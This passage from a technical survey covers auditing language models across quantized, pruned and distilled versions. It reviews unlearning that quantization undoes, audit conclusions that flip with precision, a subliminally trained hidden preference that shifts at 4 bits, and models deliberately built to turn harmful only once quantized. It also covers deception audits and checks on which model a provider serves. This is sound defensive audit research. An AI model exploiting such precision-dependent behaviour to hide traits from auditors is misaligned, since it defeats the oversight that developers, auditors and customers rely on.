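Both repairs bring forgetting close to the level of a model that never saw the articles, but they lose 14 and about 8 points on material the model should have kept. In one test with the novels, a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 under SURE even before quantization, and Zhang and colleagues say the method is very sensitive to its settings.

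Khan and Sohel's repair kept accuracy below 5% on questions the model was meant to forget, at every precision they tested. But accuracy on questions it should still have answered was also below 5%, compared with 52% after ordinary gradient ascent. They present the repair as proof that unlearning can withstand quantization, not as a way to produce a usable model.

Sadhu and colleagues enlarged every small update in selected layers to at least the smallest gap between quantization levels. After 4-bit rounding, accuracy on hazardous biology fell another 4 points instead of recovering, and the general knowledge score stayed within 3 points of the original model's. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low scores at 4 bits for the novels and the articles. The score for questions on the removed articles rose 9.4 points to 28.8, but remained below the 36.0 of a quantized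 model never trained on them.

### Auditing a claim of removal

When a developer claims to have erased a text such as Harry Potter from a model, a 4-bit copy can provide direct evidence about the full-precision version. Rounding the weights adds no information about the text, so if the copy recites passages that a model never trained on the text can't, the knowledge must still have been in the unquantized weights. The auditor can then report that the developer suppressed the text without erasing it, even if no ordinary prompt brings it out at full precision. If the copy doesn't recite the text, that proves much less, because other methods, such as a little further training, might still recover it.

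A claim about behaviour needs a separate test at each precision. R1-1776's customers needed to know whether the service would answer them, and the presence of old refusals somewhere in the 16-bit weights didn't settle that. The auditor should run the same prompts on the model from before and after the removal, and on quantized copies of both. If the quantized copies behave alike while the unquantized models differ, quantization has undone the removal. If possible, the comparison should include a model that never had the behaviour, since some overlap with a removed text is normal even for such a model.

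Unlearning benchmarks have begun to test models after quantization. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, scores how well evidence of forgetting persists. The score is capped at 1, so an apparent improvement caused by damage to the model gets no extra credit.

All these cases were accidents or tests of honest attempts at removal, but developers can also deliberately build models that behave differently once quantized.

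## Complete audits repeated at more than one precision

Researchers have built models that appear harmless before quantization and behave harmfully afterwards. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026) cites work by Egashira and colleagues on such models. The most direct way to catch a difference like this, deliberate or not, is to run the whole audit on both the original and quantized versions and compare the conclusions. Few researchers have done so, and most of those who have, including Rager and colleagues, who studied R1-1776, tested only one or two models.

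### HindsightBench at three precisions

A test of whether a language model would have made good investment decisions in September 2008 is worthless if the model remembers the crash. HindsightBench measures how much such knowledge affects a model's forecasts.

The model receives a monthly summary of US economic data, containing only what was public at the time, and proposes eight trading ideas. Some are bearish, meaning that they expect prices to fall. Jia calculates how much more often the model is bearish in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm ones. He does this once with the date in the prompt and once with the date and any clues to it removed:

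$$\text{date effect} = \text{gap}_{\text{with date}} - \text{gap}_{\text{without date}}$$

If the gap is 30 points with the date and 15 without it, the date effect is 15 points. The economic data are the same in both prompts, so the extra pessimism must come from what the model associates with the date.

Jia ran this audit on Qwen3.6-27B at three precisions, with the FP8 copy as the baseline. He had preregistered that he would call a result stable if each version's 95% interval contained the other's estimate.

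| Version | Date effect | 95% interval | Compared with FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | +19.3 points | 10.8 to 28.5 | Baseline |
| 4-bit AWQ | +17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 | Stable |
| 16 bits | +5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 | Not stable |

An auditor using either compressed copy would have reported that the date clearly changes the model's forecasts, but the 16-bit reference model shows no clear effect. Checking one copy against the other would have made the result look robust, because the two copies agree.

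Two other findings did hold at both precisions. When Jia put a false date on the data, the 16-bit model's pessimism shifted with the false date by 15.4 points, a result that counted as stable under the same rule. The last month whose market outcome the model could recall was the same at FP8 and at 16 bits.

Jia traces the unstable result to the prompts without a date, where the gap was +6.6 points at 16 bits and −3.5 in FP8. The published figures imply gaps of about 12 and 16 points with the date, so the undated prompts account for roughly three quarters of the difference in date effect between the two precisions. The 16-bit model was more pessimistic about crisis months even without the date, perhaps because it partly recognised the period or because the data themselves looked bad, so its smaller date effect doesn't mean that it has less hindsight.

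Jia treats this as borderline evidence. The 16-bit estimate combines two complete repetitions that differed strongly, and the interval for the undated gap barely excludes zero. A rough calculation supports his caution. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the date effect is 13.7 points larger in FP8 than at 16 bits, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 25. For AWQ it is 11.6 points larger than at 16 bits, but the interval runs from about −2 to 25, so the difference could be due to chance.

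The stability rule can also be too lenient, because wide intervals make it easier to pass. By the same calculation, a 90% interval for the difference between AWQ and FP8 runs from about −14 to +10 points. An equivalence test would therefore need a margin of about 14 points to count the two as equivalent, which is as large as the difference that failed the rule.

Repeating the audit more times on each version would help. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used repeated samples from an unchanged model to estimate how large a change a test of fine-tuned models could miss. The same check would work for quantization.

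Some robustness checks leave out the 16-bit model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which studies how similar a model's repeated answers are to one another, compares a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with an 8-bit copy on 30 questions. At one similarity threshold, all ten answers to a question formed a single group for 2 of the 30 questions in both copies. At a slightly lower threshold, this happened for 19 questions in the 4-bit copy and 8 in the 8-bit copy. The paper relies on the first threshold to conclude that quantization doesn't distort its results. Even if that is the better threshold, the check can't show whether either copy matches the 16-bit model.

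### A fairness audit that passed only in FP8

When an audit has a fixed pass mark, a small change can reverse its conclusion. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes fairness audits that change the arithmetic but keep the same model, records and decision threshold. One audit compared how a model with 24 billion weights classified the employment status of men and women. The limit for both fairness measures was 0.05.

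| | 32-bit reference | FP8 in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 45% | 54% |
| Difference in selection rates between the sexes | 0.0567 | 0.0417 |
| Difference in error rates between the sexes | 0.0515 | 0.0394 |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

The two fairness gaps fell by only 1.5 and 1.2 percentage points, but the reference was just over the limit, so the drop was enough to bring them under it. Both versions would have passed with a limit of 0.07 and failed with a limit of 0.03.

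The share of people selected changed more, rising by 9 points at the same threshold. Resetting the threshold so that both versions selected 45% would show whether the fairness gap had changed or only the number of people selected. The paper says that it does not show FP8 to be fairer. The two versions also differed in more than the number format, since one ran in vLLM and the other in strict 32-bit arithmetic.

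According to the study, this case should not be taken as typical. In the first of its two tiers of tests, ordinary changes of precision did not routinely reverse the audits' conclusions. Still, the case suggests that auditors should report how far a result is from the limit, because a narrow pass on a compressed copy is weak evidence that the reference model would pass.

### A billing audit that tolerated quantization

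Some audits look for an effect much larger than anything compression is likely to cause. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) develops a test for overcharging by companies that bill by the token. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. If a model writes "Morocco" as one token, a dishonest provider could report "Mor", "oc" and "co" and charge for three.

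The auditor uses their own copy of the model to estimate how many tokens it would normally need for the answer. The difference between the reported number and this estimate, *E*, is the evidence from answer *i*. A running score combines the evidence:

$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1 + \lambda E_i), \qquad M_0 = 1$$

The auditor accuses the provider when the score passes 20. The constant *λ* sets how much each answer affects the score and was 0.08 for the smallest Llama model. If the provider adds one token to every answer, the score grows by 8% each time and passes 20 after 39 answers. For an honest provider, *E* averages zero, so the score does not grow on average.

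This guarantee requires the auditor to have the same model as the provider. Velasco and colleagues also tested cases where the auditor has the unquantized model and the provider serves a compressed copy. They used an FP8 copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a copy of Gemma-3-1B with 8-bit weights and activations, and a GGUF copy of Ministral-8B whose quantization level they don't state. They report that the test remained robust, but they graph the results without listing error rates.

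A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this is plausible. Let *p* and *q* be the two versions' probabilities for the different ways of dividing the same answer into tokens, and let *ℓ* be the number of tokens. The expected lengths can differ by at most

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)\,(\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min})$$

If the total variation is 0.04 and the longest plausible division has three more tokens than the shortest, quantization shifts the expected length by at most 0.12 tokens. That is far less than the one to three tokens that the simulated dishonest providers tried to add to each answer.

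Even such a small shift matters in a long audit if it always goes in the same direction. With a shift of 0.12 tokens per answer and no random variation, the score would reach only 2.6 after 100 answers, where Velasco and colleagues stopped. After 314 answers it would pass 20, and the auditor would accuse an honest provider.

HindsightBench also averages over many answers, but its date effect is a difference between two gaps that both depend on only 11 crisis months. Averaging doesn't protect a conclusion from a shift that is large compared with the effect, or from noise in a small set of important cases.

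### Signs of distress and the rules for excluding answers

An independent researcher's preregistered study from August 2026 shows how much a conclusion can depend on which answers are counted. The researcher tested whether quantization changes behaviour that might be relevant to a model's welfare, such as expressing distress or choosing to end a conversation, but leaves open whether the models experience anything.

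Before collecting data, the researcher predicted that quantization would change the outcome of more scenarios than chance could explain and would shift average scores, without predicting a direction. The researcher also predicted that the effects would grow as bit width fell and that repeated answers would vary more.

The researcher mainly tested Qwen3-4B at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits, and reduced its precision by simple rounding. In 154 scenarios, the model could end the conversation with a tool. In 60 others, a simulated user rejected the model's work six times, and a larger Qwen model scored Qwen3-4B's frustration from 0 to 10. The researcher ran every scenario ten times at each precision, and used SmolLM3-3B to check the method because Prasad and Pal had found that model unusually sensitive to compression.

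The study excluded a version from its main conclusions if perplexity rose more than 1.5-fold or if more than 10% of the answers were invalid. This rule is sensible because a judge may mistake a broken model's output for distress. It excluded the 3-bit Qwen, whose perplexity rose from 18 to 511.

The screening software then excluded every version of SmolLM3, including the 16-bit original, because it counted repeated answers as a loop, a sign of a broken model. But the simulated user had repeated the same rejection word for word, and the model often reasonably gave the same answer again. The researcher changed the rule so that an answer counted as a loop only if the model gave it to at least three different messages.

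Under the corrected rule, SmolLM3 with simple 4-bit rounding ended conversations through refusal or aversion 6.1 percentage points more often than the original, while its AWQ copy showed no significant change.

The researcher noticed the error because it excluded the 16-bit model too, but a milder error could have gone unnoticed. The AWQ copy repeated an answer to the same message 4.4 percentage points more often than the original. If the faulty screen had rejected 8% of the original's answers and 12.4% of the copy's, the 10% rule would have kept the original and removed the copy. The study would then have excluded the copy because of behaviour that compression had changed. To guard against this, an auditor can report results with and without the exclusions, and the share of answers excluded at each precision.

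For Qwen3-4B, the average rate of ending conversations barely changed at 8 or 4 bits. But at 4 bits, 31.8% of the scenarios had a different majority outcome, compared with 12.6% expected from random sampling alone. The 8-bit copy showed no clear excess over the rate expected from sampling.

Frustration scores rose by 0.9 points at 4 bits in the original experiment, and by 1.36 points in a follow-up with new scenarios. The 8-bit copy showed no clear change in either experiment. Adjusting for the greater length and repetitiveness of the 4-bit answers reduced the follow-up's increase to 0.61 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The increase in the original experiment remained significant after the same adjustment.

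It is unclear which figure is right. If long answers mislead the judge, the adjustment corrects an error. But the researcher read some of the transcripts and found that the extra text was often self-criticism. If the model expresses frustration by criticising itself at length, the adjustment removes part of what the study set out to measure.

Repeated answers varied more, as predicted, in the first experiment but not in the follow-up. Probes trained on the 16-bit model still worked at 4 bits, which agrees with Duan's results for other probes.

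### A hidden preference at 4 bits

The clearest evidence on hidden behaviour concerns a harmless preference for pandas. Masud and Shefa used subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data. They told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained other copies on those lists. The lists never mentioned pandas, but the trained copies often named the panda as their favourite animal.

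For comparison, they trained control models on lists from a copy without the preference, and other models on text that mentioned pandas openly. The table gives the average probability of answering "panda" to 50 questions about favourite animals. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two separately trained models. HQQ, like NF4, is a quantization method that needs no calibration data.

| Version | Controls | Trained on numbers | Trained on text about pandas |
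|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| HQQ, 8 bits | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

An auditor using the NF4 copy would find a preference only about 10 points stronger than in the controls, when the true difference at 16 bits is about 37 points. An auditor using the 4-bit HQQ copy would overestimate that difference. The two methods' rounding errors were almost equally large, so their size doesn't explain why the results differ.

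Masud and Shefa then shuffled HQQ's errors within small groups of weights. Depending on the shuffle, the preference, measured relative to the controls, was 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength. The average across the four shuffles was about 0.9, which gives some support for averaging over several 4-bit copies, though four is a small sample.

More than 99% of the fine-tuning, measured along the original direction of the weight changes, survived both methods. This fits the earlier calculation, in which rounding preserves the average change but adds noise. That noise can evidently alter a behaviour greatly even when the fine-tuning remains in the weights.

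Masud and Shefa's experiment doesn't establish that this instability is unique to subliminal traits, although they describe it that way. The models trained on panda text reached the same strength after 9 training steps, while the others took 342, and their weights changed by a different amount. They also tested only one preference in one model.

### Deception, awareness of tests and dangerous capabilities

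No published study appears to have repeated a full audit of dangerous capabilities, strategic deception or awareness of being tested at several precisions. The closest studies cover narrower questions. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) tests whether quantized models are truthful but, by its own account, doesn't fully capture deception in pursuit of a goal over several turns. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) finds that models fail to recognise their own quantization, which is a separate question from whether quantization affects their ability to recognise a test.

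*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measures deceptive answers in models with up to 405 billion weights. It stores the original weights in 4 bits because the largest model would not otherwise fit on the available hardware, and it reports results comparable to those at 16 bits. Its evaluations use 200 prompts. If 10% of the answers changed between deceptive and truthful, a paired test on 200 prompts could reliably show only that the deception rates at the two precisions differ by less than about 6.5 percentage points.

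A repeated audit of deception should also test reasoning models with reasoning on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Nobody seems to have tested whether quantization has a similar effect, but if it does, an audit with reasoning on could miss it.

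Results on ordinary benchmarks are the best available guide to how compression affects dangerous capabilities. Strong compression mostly lowers scores on tasks with long reasoning or long inputs, so an audit of a compressed copy is more likely to underestimate a dangerous capability than to overestimate it. If the copy falls just short of a danger threshold, the auditor should repeat the test on the reference model before reporting that the model is below the threshold.

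## Pruned, distilled and smaller models as substitutes

An auditor whose hardware can't hold even a 4-bit copy of the reference model may test a pruned version or a smaller model with a similar name. Both have less in common with the reference model than a quantized copy does.

| Version tested | Weights shared with the reference model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | All, slightly moved | The same |
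| Pruned copy | Those that remain, often half | The same |
| Distilled model | Usually none | Its own, on the reference model's outputs |
| Smaller family member | None | Its own, often by a similar recipe |

### Pruned copies

If the weights follow a bell curve and pruning sets the smallest half to zero, the relative weight error works out to about 0.27. That is two and a half times the 0.107 that Varshney measured for 4-bit rounding in groups. Wanda, a popular pruning method that chooses weights more carefully, multiplies each weight's size by the strength of its input activations on calibration data and removes the weights with the smallest products.

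Pruning rarely reduces the memory an auditor needs, because ordinary software still stores the pruned weights as zeros. *UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B used 20.4 GB of GPU memory both before and after half its weights were pruned, while a 4-bit copy used 10.5 GB. Auditors have a better reason to study a pruned model when a company plans to deploy one.

Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning, quantization and distillation on more than 40 datasets. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that each version kept. The two distilled models are unusual in that they start from the original's own weights.

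| Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, half pruned with Wanda | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95.1 | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit AWQ | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, half pruned with Wanda | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 91.9 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

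The pruned Llama lost most of its reasoning ability but none of its safety score, while the pruned Qwen kept much more of its reasoning but lost almost a quarter of its safety score. Across all 17 combinations of model and method, the correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, but retained performance is clearly not a reliable predictor of retained safety.

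The choice of calibration data matters more for pruning than for quantization. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B and calibrated on mathematics and science problems instead of general web text, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, compared with 76.8% for the unpruned model. Quantized models did not benefit significantly from the same change.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, repeated their BBQ test of stereotyped answers on pruned models. After Wanda removed half of Mistral-7B's weights, perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers went from 28.2% to 51.9%. In Gemma-2-9B, perplexity rose by 46.5% and the share of stereotyped answers stayed at 6.5%. An auditor who used perplexity to judge which pruned model was the better stand-in for its original would have chosen Mistral-7B, even though its share of stereotyped answers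 had changed more.

The most dramatic figure deserves less weight. At 70% pruning, 47% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer drew at least one across five attempts. But Gemma's answers were split almost equally among the stereotyped person, the other person and "unknown", which looks like guessing. Five random guesses among three options would include a stereotyped one 87% of the time. The Mistral result at 50% is harder to attribute to guessing, which would have produced about 33% stereotyped answers.

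A pruned copy keeps much of the original's internal structure, and Gupte and colleagues found that an existing SAE could still describe its hidden states. But the results above show that this similarity is weak evidence that the copy's answers will match the original's.

### *Decoding Compressed Trust* and later comparisons

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, the early reference point for this question, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) scored three 13-billion-weight models on eight dimensions of trustworthiness: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness to misleading or unfamiliar inputs. They compared each model with quantized and pruned copies about half its size, and with the 7-billion-weight model from the same family.

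Hong and colleagues mostly asked which small model is best to deploy. An auditor wants to know which one most resembles the 13B model, and can also work that out from the differences they published. The table shows the average size of the eight changes, regardless of direction, on a scale of 0 to 100 points.

| Compared with the 13B model | Llama 2 Chat | Vicuna | Llama 2 without chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
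| 8-bit AWQ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8-bit GPTQ | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Half pruned, SparseGPT | 9.0 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| Half pruned, Wanda | 15.3 | 20.1 | 13.2 |
| Half pruned, smallest weights | 16.7 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| 7B family member | 6.3 | 4.8 | 24.4 |

The 8-bit copies matched the original models much more closely than the other substitutes did. Surprisingly, the two 7B chat models resembled the larger models in their families more closely than any pruned copy did, although they share no weights with them. For Llama 2 without chat training, the 7B model was the worst match of all, differing by 52 points on stereotypes. Similar chat training may have made the two chat pairs more alike, but three families are too few to settle that.

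Hong and colleagues correctly report that 8-bit quantization caused no drop of 3 points or more on any measure, but the GPTQ copy of Vicuna gained 20 points on toxicity. An auditor who tested only that copy would have reported a model much less toxic than the original. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised the ethics score of Llama 2 Chat from 54.1 to 76.3. An auditor looking only for losses would also count this as preserved trustworthiness.

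Compression to 3 bits with GPTQ clearly damaged the model, which answered about 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, compared with 10% to 60% for the less compressed versions. Its MMLU score fell by only about 8 points.

Later studies confirm that quantization preserves these scores better than pruning, and show that an overall score can hide changes in its components. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to prune half of Llama-3.1-8B, setting two in every four weights to zero, a pattern that suits GPUs. The overall trust score fell by only 4.2 points, but ethics fell by 22 and robustness by 24, while fairness rose by 36. *LLMCBench* (2024) has the same weakness in how it combines robustness and truthfulness. Under its formula, a compressed model that gains a tenth on one and loses a tenth on the other scores slightly higher than the original.

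The newer studies disagree about which quantization methods work better. Lin and colleagues recommend GPTQ over AWQ. In the tests by von Rad and colleagues, GPTQ kept only 84% and 87% of the two models' safety scores, well below AWQ. Lin and colleagues did not test whether models refuse harmful requests, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

The name DeepSeek-R1 covers models with very different origins. R1 itself has 671 billion weights and started from DeepSeek's own base model. According to the developer's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company also fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without the reinforcement learning used to train R1. The largest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It contains none of R1's weights, so rounding or pruning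 R1 could not produce it.

Audits often shorten the names of distilled models. Rager and colleagues call the distilled 70B model "DeepSeek-R1-70B" and in places simply "DeepSeek-R1". They found that it refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and that its refused topics differed substantially from Llama-3.3-70B's. The two models differ only by the fine-tuning on R1's samples, so the refusals probably came from those samples, and R1 may well refuse similar topics. But Rager and colleagues did not test R1, so their list of topics describes only the distilled model.

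In 96% of its refusals, the 70B model closed its reasoning without writing anything. When Rager and colleagues forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, so empty reasoning accompanies refusals more than it causes them. R1 may have learned the same habit in training, or it may not have it.

A team at the telecommunications company China Unicom tested R1 and the distilled models on the same Chinese safety benchmark, which has one part with multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and another with risky questions that a model should refuse. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for R1, and the follow-up, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), reports those for the other two models.

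| | R1 (671B) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content recognised | 71.4% | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| Risky questions refused | 67.6% | 55.1% | 52.5% |
| Harmful answers | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.9% |

The distilled model is much closer to Llama than to R1 in recognising risky content and in refusals. Distillation moved it 30% of the way from Llama's score to R1's on the first measure and 17% of the way on the second. The percentages imply about 460 risky questions, which is too few to distinguish the distilled model's refusal rate from Llama's but enough to distinguish it from R1's. The distilled model's harm rate appears to be about halfway between the other two, although averages in the second paper imply that R1's rate is about 0.7%, not zero.

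An auditor who used the 70B model in place of R1 would therefore have overstated how well R1 recognises risky content and understated how often it refuses.

R1 and the distilled model both rarely refused questions about discrimination, so that weakness would have shown up in an audit of either. Their refusal rates still matched poorly, with R1 refusing 32.0% of these questions and the distilled model 19.8%. Llama refused 25.9% before distillation, so distillation moved it further from R1.

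Larger distilled models did not always match R1 more closely. In recognising risky content, the distilled Qwen-7B (66.5%) and Llama-8B (76.5%) were both closer to R1 than the 70B model.

The distilled 70B model scores 94.5% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, fairly close to R1's 97.3%. The gap is wider on harder tests. The distilled model scores 70.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, and its competitive programming rating is 1633, compared with 2029. The distilled model's scores give a rough lower limit on what R1 can do, but the safety comparison gives no such limit.

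Anyone who repeats the safety comparison through a hosted interface also has to find out whether the provider filters the answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts without the company's risk control system and 4.3% with it. Comparing the filtered service with a distilled model run locally would therefore mostly measure the effect of the filter.

### Distillation from a close relative

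A distilled model can be a poor substitute in an audit even when it starts as a pruned copy of the full model. Minitron cuts Llama-3.1-8B to about half its size, then retrains what remains with the full model as teacher. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, the version with narrower layers kept 95% of the original's knowledge score but only 54% of its truthfulness score.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate Qwen2.5-7B. All four of the smaller model's trust scores improved, but only ethics and privacy moved closer to the 7B model's scores. In robustness and fairness, the 3B model had already scored higher than the 7B model, so distillation widened the gap.

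### Fitting a trend across sizes

Developers routinely use small models to predict how large ones will perform. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxy models trained by the same recipe with a thousandth of the computing power. The paper warns that such predictions can fail when the mix of training data or other parts of the recipe change.

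Published families often break this condition. For instance, the two smallest R1 distilled models started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, while the 14B and 32B models started from general ones. A trend across the four would mix the effect of size with that of the mathematical specialisation.

If the recipes do match, an auditor can run the same test on every available size and fit a curve. For an error rate *E* and a model with *N* weights, a common choice is

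$$E(N) = E_\infty + A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where *E*∞ is the error that remains however large the model gets, and *A* and *α* describe how quickly the rest shrinks. Suppose the error is 20% at 1 billion weights, 14% at 4 billion and 11% at 16 billion. Each fourfold increase in size halves the improvement, from 6 points to 3, so the curve predicts a further 1.5 points and an error of 9.5% at 64 billion. A straight line through the last two results would predict 8%.

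This curve has three unknowns, so it always fits results from three model sizes exactly. The auditor therefore needs at least a fourth size, and should fit the curve without the largest model they can test, then check how well it predicts that model's result. A curve that is off by 5 points at that size can't support a claim about a model ten times larger.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) applies this check to probes for safety-relevant information. Laws fitted on three or more smaller models predicted the next model's probe error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest of those models. When the fit used six sizes, 10 of 12 predictions were within 0.02. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the next size up, and probe error changes smoothly with model size.

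Behaviour can be much less regular. The scores that Lin and colleagues published for Qwen2.5 allow a simple test, which is to draw a straight line through the 1.5B and 3B scores, with model size on a logarithmic scale, and extend it to predict the 7B score.

| Trust score | 1.5B | 3B | Predicted for 7B | Actual 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 77.5 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Robustness | 69.4 | 68.8 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
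| Privacy | 40.9 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| Fairness | 71.8 | 30.0 | −21 | 28.3 |

Three predictions are within 2 points, and the fourth is impossible. The 0.5B model scored 49.0 on fairness, so the scores rise and then fall sharply as the models grow, and no simple curve would have improved the prediction. An auditor who had tested only the 1.5B model would have rated the 7B model's fairness at more than twice its actual score.

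Measuring something different on the small model can also help. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) treats the choice of measure as the central problem and looks for the small-model measure that correlates best with the large model's results. A good correlation lets a developer choose between two sets of training data, but it doesn't by itself give the large model's score, which an auditor has to report.

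### Abilities that a small model lacks

When a small model fails a task completely, there may be no trend to fit. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently, and all of them must succeed.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model at the 80% level will more likely than not fail all 50 attempts. The auditor would then record the ability as absent, although a moderate improvement in each step would make the task feasible. Scoring the steps separately gives a result above zero, which the auditor can extrapolate from. Real steps aren't independent because a capable agent can notice and correct a mistake, so a larger model's success may rise even faster than in the table.

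Dangerous capabilities seem to increase with model size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates them by multiplying how often a model answers dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that require similar knowledge. The gap in this estimate between models with and without safeguards widened with size in both families tested, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. An audit of a small model could therefore underestimate the harm a large one can do if someone removes its safeguards, even if both models refuse equally often.

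In early experiments, DeepSeek tried to teach a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The same approach worked on 32B, 230B and 671B models. Someone who tested only the two small models would have concluded that the method didn't work.

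Size was only part of the explanation, however. DeepSeek later applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a 7B model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. The distilled 7B model, trained on R1's samples, reached 55.5%. The first 7B model's failure therefore did not show the limit of what a 7B model could learn.

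## Identifying the served version and disclosing its precision

An auditor who can't run the reference model may test it through a hosted interface, but the provider may be serving a compressed copy. Perplexity, for example, evaluated the unquantized R1-1776 but served customers a quantized one. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a customer receives only text and can't tell whether the provider quantized the weights more than it advertised.

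### Comparing the service with known copies

If the weights are public, the auditor can test which of two versions better explains the service's answers. The auditor collects text that the service sampled at a temperature of 1, runs it through versions *A* and *B*, and adds up how much more probable *A* makes each token:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_A(x_t)}{p_B(x_t)}$$

If the service runs *A*, each token adds the KL divergence between the two versions to the sum on average. If it runs *B*, each token subtracts about the same amount. After *n* tokens, the sum has a standard deviation of roughly √(2*n*·KL). The auditor therefore picks the right version 99% of the time once *n*·KL reaches about 11, although this is a calculation and not an experimental result. For the plain 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Helcig and colleagues measured, with a KL of 0.037, that takes about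 300 tokens. A copy with a KL of 0.001 takes about 11,000.

Testing a real service takes more text than this, because the differences between versions are concentrated at the few tokens where the leading candidates have similar probabilities. A hidden system prompt or a filter on unlikely tokens also changes the probabilities. The test can only compare versions the auditor has, and the service may be running another one. It requires just one pass of the reference model over a short text, which a small GPU can do one layer at a time.

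A developer could publish a test set with the reference model's result on every question, so that anyone can check a provider against it. Comparing results question by question would reveal more than comparing average scores. At the rates Kübler and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B, a service running the 16-bit model would differ from the published results on at most 27 of 1,000 questions, and an FP8 copy on 87. But a 16-bit model with 8-bit attention and cache would differ on about as many questions as the FP8 copy, and a different chat template would also change some results, so the test can show that something changed without identifying the cause.

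### Checks that need the provider's help

Checking a model's activations identifies the served version much faster than checking its text. A paper listed by MATS, a research training programme, describes Activation-DiFR, which compresses activations into short fingerprints that can be checked later. The method detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens, but the provider has to supply the fingerprints.

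Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use a watermark instead. Before deployment, a trusted auditor picks a secret list of about 30% of the vocabulary for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words. The provider activates the add-on only when the model writes the short summary of its reasoning that some services show beside an answer. The auditor later counts the listed words in a summary and compares the total with the 16-bit model's usual count.

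The table shows how often this test flagged a quantized version that the provider presented as the 16-bit model. At the threshold used, the test wrongly flags 1% of genuine 16-bit summaries. The ranges cover mathematics, programming and general questions.

| Model | 8-bit version flagged | 4-bit version flagged | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.6–99.9% | 96.8–99.9% | 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.6–44.5% | 34.2–78.6% | 0.701 |
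| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.6–99.1% | 99.5–99.7% | 0.995 |
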